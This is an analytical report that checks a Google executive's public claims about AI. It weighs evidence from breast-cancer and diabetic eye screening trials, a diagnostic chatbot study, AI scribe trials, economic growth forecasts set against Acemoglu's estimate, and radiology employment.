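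In the MASAI trial, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group, 76 more than the 262 in the other group (Hernström and colleagues, 2025). The rates published by Gommers and colleagues work out to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group over the next two years, about 11 fewer than the 93 in the other. Some of the remaining 65 or so extra cancers would have turned up at a later screening, and finding them sooner may help. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. The trial's sensitivity figure doesn't distinguish between these, because it counts both as successes. If the AI group has correspondingly fewer cancers at later screenings, that would suggest the software mostly found them earlier.

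The software is unlikely to be finding mainly harmless disease. Most of the extra cancers in MASAI were invasive, meaning they had grown into surrounding tissue, and these are more likely to be dangerous than cancers still confined to the milk ducts. In the British data, Kelly and colleagues classed 93% of the cancers found only with the AI's help as high risk. These results don't show how many lives the software would save, which would take many more years of follow-up to learn.

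### Eye scans in Thailand and India

Porat's eye-screening example has the strongest support from actual use. In May 2025 she said that Google and its partners had done more than 700,000 scans, and that reaching 6 million over the next decade "results in the early intervention that saves eyesight". By October 2026 the total was about 1 million.

At that pace Google will miss the target. The increase of 300,000 in a little over 16 months is roughly 220,000 scans a year, and reaching 6 million by mid-2035 would take about 580,000 a year from now on. The target is still possible, because both totals are rounded and programmes like this can speed up. But even 580,000 a year is small compared with the need. India alone has about 100 million adults with diabetes, and doctors generally advise regular eye checks for all of them.

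Google's system had problems when it was first used in clinics. Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in Thailand, where patients had previously waited up to ten weeks for an eye specialist to review their photographs. The system could return a result in minutes, but it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because the nurses had taken them in rooms that were not dark enough. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day. At one clinic the internet failed for two hours, and nurses screened 100 people instead of the expected 200.

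Later results were much better. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) used the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, with specialists checking its decisions. It caught 91% of cases that threatened sight, compared with 85% for the specialists, and raised about as many false alarms. In India, Brant and colleagues (2025) had American eye doctors regrade a sample of about 1% of the photographs from 45 sites. The software identified 97% of the severe cases and correctly cleared 96% of the other patients. About 13% of the 4,537 patients in the sample had photographs too poor to grade. The Indian study is valuable because few companies have published checks of a medical AI after years of everyday use.

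None of these studies measured whether patients kept their sight. To keep their sight, patients with a bad result have to reach an eye clinic and get laser treatment or injections in time. Mathenge and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of a different AI system with 275 patients in Rwanda. Of those who got an immediate result from the AI, 52% went to the specialist as advised, compared with 40% of those who waited days for a human grader.

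Screening probably saves sight when treatment follows. Liew and colleagues (2014) found that diabetic eye disease was no longer the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults in England and Wales, for the first time in at least five decades. They suggested that national screening and better control of diabetes had contributed. People graded the screening photographs, and the NHS treated patients for free. Porat's claim about eyesight is therefore plausible where treatment is available, but a count of scans cannot confirm it.

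### A chatbot that takes medical histories

Google is also testing whether AI can talk to patients before they see a doctor. Its chatbot AMIE asks about symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested it at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and The Lancet published their study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, in October 2026.

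Of 114 enrolled patients, 98 completed both the chat and the appointment, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Doctors watched every chat live and never had to stop one under the safety rules they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. They also noted one statement that AMIE had made up. Doctors who read the transcript before the visit found that it helped them prepare in 33 of 44 cases.

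There were no safety stops in 98 chats, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean many dangerous conversations in a busy health system. Alphabet paid for the study, and Google announced it under the title *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anything. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a trial that could answer that question.

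### What happens to doctors' skill

Doctors who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when the doctors worked without AI, the rate was 22.4%.

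The study was observational, so something besides the AI may have changed. The centres did many more colonoscopies after they introduced the AI, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Even with the AI on, doctors found growths in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before it was introduced. This suggests that the workload or the mix of patients also played a part. Randomised trials generally show that doctors find more growths with AI than without it, so a clinic that always has the software may still find more than it would have without it.

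Loss of skill would matter more in the kind of breast screening the NHS might adopt, because a human panel would be expected to catch the AI's errors. Doctors can also defer to a wrong answer without losing any skill. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with ratings supposedly from an AI. Very experienced radiologists judged 82% of the mammograms correctly when the rating was right, but 46% when it was wrong. Steiner and colleagues could not test for this effect with LYNA, because the software marked at least one suspicious area on every slide that contained cancer.

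### Does better detection democratize care?

Porat's claim that AI can democratize healthcare is strongest where patients would otherwise have no specialist, or a ten-week wait, as in the Thai clinics. There, software that is only as good as a specialist is a large improvement. The claim is weaker for mammograms, because software that reads them doesn't provide the X-ray machine, the biopsy or the surgeon.

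Black women in the United States report having mammograms at least as often as white women, so a shortage of mammograms does not explain most of the 38% gap in breast cancer deaths that Lake cites. Black women are more likely to have aggressive tumours and to face delays or gaps in follow-up and treatment. Better reading of mammograms could help if Black women now get poorer readings, and Kelly and colleagues saw no notable differences in their model's accuracy between ethnic groups in Britain. But better reading would not shorten the wait for surgery after a diagnosis.

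Porat told the oncologists that detection must come with treatment, but her claim that AI is the "only way" to democratize healthcare leaves treatment out. Cykert and colleagues (2019) tested another way at two American cancer centres. They used software to warn staff when a patient missed an appointment or a stage of treatment, gave patients a trained nurse to help them, and showed doctors their own patients' completion rates by race. Before these changes, 80% of Black patients and 87% of white patients with early lung or breast cancer completed treatment. With them, 88% and 90% did.

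## Economic growth and time saved

Porat told the oncologists in May 2025 that AI could raise global GDP by "about $20 trillion by 2030". She put the gain for the United States at $4 trillion, both at Stanford in 2025 and in New York in June 2026. According to Lichtenberg, she put the gain for Saudi Arabia at $200 billion in Riyadh in October 2025. The published accounts of these talks attribute the figures to economists or unnamed estimates, which makes the original forecasts hard to find.

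### Where the trillions come from

Porat's $20 trillion figure probably comes from IDC, a market research company. IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Will Contribute $19.9 Trillion to the Global Economy through 2030* (2024) gives a cumulative total over several years. For 2030 alone, IDC expected $4.9 trillion, or 3.5% of global GDP, according to Axios' *AI will add $19.9 trillion to global economy by 2030, IDC predicts* (2024). Porat left out the word "cumulative", so a listener could easily think the world economy would be $20 trillion bigger in 2030, about four times what IDC forecast. Her number was also slightly out of date, because IDC had raised its total to $22.3 trillion the month before.

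IDC counts much more than AI's benefits to its users. It starts with AI companies' sales, then uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to add the revenue of suppliers such as builders and power companies. It also adds the gains of businesses that adopt AI and the household spending of everyone who earns wages from any of this activity. IDC estimates that every new dollar businesses spend on AI in 2030 will generate $4.60. But without the data centres, the builders and the electricity would have produced something else, and input-output models generally don't subtract that. Porat used a similar multiplier in New York, where Hinchliffe heard her say that each job at a Google data centre leads to nine more.

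The Saudi figure appears to come from Public First's *Saudi Arabia’s AI Future*, a study that Google commissioned. It estimates that generative AI could add 727 billion riyals (about $194 billion) to the economy, or 19% of the value that Saudi industries produce. *Google's Economic Impact in Saudi Arabia and the UAE for 2024* (Nakache, 2025) dates the gain to 2030. The gain seems to be yearly, since Public First compares it with a year's output. Other forecasts are lower. PwC's *US$320 billion by 2030?* puts the gain at $135.2 billion in 2030, or 12.4% of GDP. According to the World Bank, the Saudi communications ministry modelled AI market growth of 20% a year and found GDP growth only 0.6% above the baseline from 2024 to 2030.

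The $4 trillion figure is the hardest to trace. *Google's 'radical rethink'*, an account of Porat's talk by Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), describes it as the amount AI could add each year by 2030. In the Economic Club of New York recording, she said the gain would come "over the next several years", which could mean a yearly gain or a total. Krishna seems to have taken it as yearly, because he compared it with a future GDP of $40 trillion.

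Porat, Kurian and colleagues (2025), in *Powering a New Era of American Innovation*, promise only "trillions of dollars" over the coming decade, and cite Goldman Sachs, McKinsey, Accenture and the OECD. Goldman's estimate of a 15% gain from full adoption is a possible source, since 15% of US GDP in 2024 was about $4.4 trillion. But Goldman did not expect that gain by 2030. It forecast that AI would start to measurably affect US GDP in 2027 and would be adding 0.4 percentage points to growth by 2034. KPMG's *Generative AI and Economic Growth* (2025) is closer on timing, estimating a gain of up to $2.84 trillion by 2030 if businesses adopt generative AI rapidly.

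Porat was more careful with the central bankers at Jackson Hole, telling them that growth could "potentially" be in the trillions globally over ten years. She also cited a Congressional Budget Office projection of how the national debt would change if AI raised productivity growth by half a percentage point a year.

### How large is $4 trillion?

US GDP is roughly $32 trillion a year, so an extra $4 trillion would make the economy about 12.5% larger. To reach that in five years, growth would have to be about 2.4 percentage points higher every year. The economy normally grows by 2% to 3% a year, so AI would have to roughly double the growth rate, starting immediately. An increase of 2.4 points is nearly five times the boost in the budget office's projection.

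If $4 trillion is instead a total over five years, the claim is much smaller. A gain that rises evenly from $0.27 trillion in the first year to $1.33 trillion in the fifth adds up to $4 trillion. It would leave the economy only about 4% larger at the end of the five years, with annual growth about 0.8 percentage points higher. That is still optimistic, but many economists would find it much easier to believe.

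Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, expects far less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work tasks in the US economy. He assumed that companies would find it worth automating 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. For those tasks he took a saving in labour costs of 27%, the average from two experiments with early AI tools. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so the saving in total costs is about 14%. The whole calculation is:

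20% × 23% × 27% × 53% ≈ 0.66%

This is Acemoglu's estimate of the ten-year gain in total factor productivity (output growth not explained by more labour or capital). Companies would also invest more, which brings the gain in GDP to about 1.1%. At today's GDP, that is about $350 billion a year after a decade, which is less than a tenth of Porat's figure and would take twice as long to reach.

### Why other economists expect more

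Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, compared the two estimates in the World Economic Forum's *AI-driven growth* (2024). He mainly objects that Acemoglu counts only tasks that are cost-effective to automate today. Goldman allows for wider adoption later and for workers moving into new jobs. Curto Millet cites research by David Autor and colleagues, who attributed 85% of employment growth over 80 years to new kinds of work that technology created.

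In a 2025 podcast from the World Economic Forum, Curto Millet also cited experiments in which AI helped call-centre workers resolve 14% more issues an hour and professionals write 40% faster. Acemoglu averaged the results of the same two experiments to get 27%. The two economists therefore largely agree about how much AI helped with a given task, but disagree about how many tasks it will affect and what people will do with the time saved.

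In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into Acemoglu's formula. Their results ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The median was 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's own figure.

Some of Acemoglu's inputs are out of date because AI has improved. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a custom-built system. A business can now rent a general model that handles text, images and software. The 27% came from studies of a call-centre assistant introduced in 2020 and 2021, which suggested replies, and an early version of ChatGPT, which drafted short texts. Current agents can complete long tasks, including software work that would take a person a day.

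More optimistic inputs raise Acemoglu's estimate a lot, but not to $4 trillion by 2030. If companies automate half of the tasks that AI can affect instead of 23%, and save 50% of the labour cost instead of 27%, productivity rises by about 2.7%. With investment in the same proportion as before, GDP rises by about 4.4% over ten years. If AI can also affect 40% of tasks instead of 20%, GDP rises by about 9%. Acemoglu's formula leaves out entirely new products and faster science, the benefits that Porat stresses most. An optimist can reasonably add to the estimate for these, but the extra growth would have to come very soon to reach $4 trillion by 2030.

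| Forecast for the United States | Gain in GDP | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Porat's $4 trillion, as a yearly gain by 2030 | 12.5% | 2.4 points |
| Porat's $4 trillion, as a five-year total | 4% by the fifth year | 0.8 points |
| OECD's favourable scenario, as Curto Millet cites it | 10% over ten years | 1 point |
| Acemoglu | 1.1% over ten years | 0.1 points |

In the survey of chief economists that the podcast discussed, 46% expected AI to add up to 5 percentage points to global GDP over ten years, and another 35% expected 5 to 10 points.

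### What had changed by late 2026

Businesses are adopting AI faster than they are profiting from it. A quarter of US businesses now use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. But in McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, about the same share as in its previous survey.

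US productivity has been growing faster, though economists disagree about why. Output per hour grew by more than 2% in 2025, compared with an average of about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who co-wrote the call-centre study, argued in early 2026 that the gains from AI were beginning to appear. But productivity growth had already picked up in 2023 and 2024, when few firms used AI.

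Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, was more cautious in June. In the San Francisco Fed's *Bloomberg Technology Summit 2026 with Mary C. Daly and Bloomberg’s Caroline Hyde* (2026), she said there was evidence of gains in particular firms and sectors, but "we haven't seen it at scale yet".

GDP is a poor measure of whether AI helps the people who use it. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the computers inside prove useless, although imported chips offset part of the increase. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal columnist's argument that AI infrastructure was adding more to growth than consumer spending. The magazine also reports that Goldman's analysis cautioned that standard indicators miss much of AI's contribution, so the statistics can either overstate or understate AI's benefits.

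### Why the gains may come late

Daly explained the delay with the history of electric power. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, which saved some energy, but they left the production line as it was. Productivity grew quickly only after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the whole factory. Businesses now have to make similar changes around AI, and Daly said many hesitate to settle on one design because the models may be very different in six months.

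Porat makes the same point by comparing AI to the steam engine, but steam raised productivity too slowly to fit her dates. Nicholas Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. Its largest contribution came after 1850, some 80 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. AI should spread much faster, because it runs on computers and phones that people already own. Still, the comparison suggests that gains will be small at first, which is a reason to doubt a forecast of $4 trillion a year by 2030.

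Porat has been less certain in print. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, begins with the question of whether AI will "actually advance" economic growth.

### The small-business survey

Porat said in New York that 80% of small businesses that use AI see higher revenue and profits. The claim almost certainly comes from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Google's *Americans are leading a new era of innovation* cites the Chamber's finding that 85% of small businesses using AI had higher sales and 84% had higher profits. *How AI is giving small businesses a major advantage* (Gevelber, 2026) attributes a similar figure, "more than 80%", to the Chamber.

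The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed 3,870 businesses with fewer than 250 employees in June 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025). If AI users in a survey like this say their sales grew, that doesn't show that AI caused the growth, because sales rise at many firms every year, if only through inflation. It is more useful to compare AI users with similar firms that don't use AI. In an earlier edition, the Chamber reported that AI users were 12 percentage points more likely than non-users to see profits rise. Even this gap may exist because growing firms have more money to spend on software.

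The survey's respondents may also be unusually keen on technology. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Empowering Small Business Report* (2025), 58% of them used generative AI. At about the same time, roughly 9% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, though that question was narrower. The Chamber also reports that 77% of small businesses in New Mexico use a cryptocurrency or stablecoin platform, which is very hard to believe.

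Payment records would be a better basis than what owners say. JPMorganChase tracked payments by 4.6 million firms for more than 500 AI tools from 2019 to 2025. This method misses free tools, but researchers could use it to compare a firm's revenue before and after it starts paying for AI.

### Doctors' and nurses' paperwork

Porat told the oncologists that clinicians lose 28 hours a week to administration. This figure matches a 2024 Harris Poll survey commissioned by Google Cloud, in which clinicians estimated their own hours. It is probably too high for American doctors. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, doctors reported working about 58 hours a week, including 13 on tasks such as notes, orders and test results and another 7 on administration such as insurance forms. Porat also said that doctors can spend a third of their time on paperwork, which is closer to these 20 hours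 than to 28.

She then said that doctors were documenting "patient explanations" 30% more efficiently and that nurses were freeing up 40% of their time on discharge reports. She named no hospital, tool or study for either figure. She later said at Jackson Hole that AI was reducing doctors' whole administrative burden by up to 30%, a much broader claim than faster documentation of one kind.

The closest trials are of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA to use one of two scribes or neither. One scribe, Nabla, cut the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with doctors who had no scribe. The other, from Microsoft, made no clear difference. A note took four or five minutes, so Nabla saved less than half a minute. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so regular users might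 save more. The doctors also reported that the scribes occasionally made errors that mattered clinically.

In a randomised trial with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin, Afshar and colleagues (2025) found that an AI scribe saved about half an hour of documentation a day. That is 2.5 hours over a five-day week, or about 9% of the 28 hours that Porat cites. Rotenstein and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians who adopted scribes with those who did not, in a non-randomised study at five academic medical centres. Adopters saved about 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments and saw roughly one extra patient every two weeks.

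The effect on burnout may matter more than the time saved. In Wisconsin, scores for exhaustion and detachment from patients improved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The UCLA doctors also reported slightly less burnout with either scribe, even though one of the scribes did not clearly save time. Perhaps doctors find it less tiring to correct a draft than to type while a patient talks. But the doctors knew whether they had the tool, which could have influenced their answers. None of these trials tested nurses' discharge reports, so Porat's 40% figure has no comparable support.

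### Radiologists and the jobs that disappear

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who then worked part-time at Google, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. Porat answered in New York that there are now more radiologists, they are in short supply, and their pay has risen.

Porat is right about the United States. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, a radiology research group, counted about 31,000 radiologists treating Medicare patients in 2014 and 36,000 in 2023. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American radiology programmes offered a record number of training places in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly.

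Porat's explanation is that an ageing population needs more scans, and that people use more of a service when it is easier to get. Mousa adds that radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, and regulators and insurers still expect a human to sign off. Software can therefore read some scans better than a specialist without replacing one. But radiology is a poor guide to jobs with fewer legal protections and less varied work, such as answering routine customer enquiries.

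Porat said in the same talk that "tasks are changing, but not careers". This seems to conflict with her admission that some jobs will disappear, but both can be true if she means most careers. Curto Millet makes a similar argument, citing the economist James Bessen's finding that only one occupation in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2016. He is less sure that his peers agree. In the survey of chief economists, 47% expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs over ten years, and 19% expected a net gain.

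Curto Millet also cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on telephone operators, most of them women, whom AT&T began to replace with automatic switching in the 1920s. The change did not reduce women's employment overall, because other work replaced the lost jobs. But some of the operators left the labour force, and others moved to lower-paid jobs.
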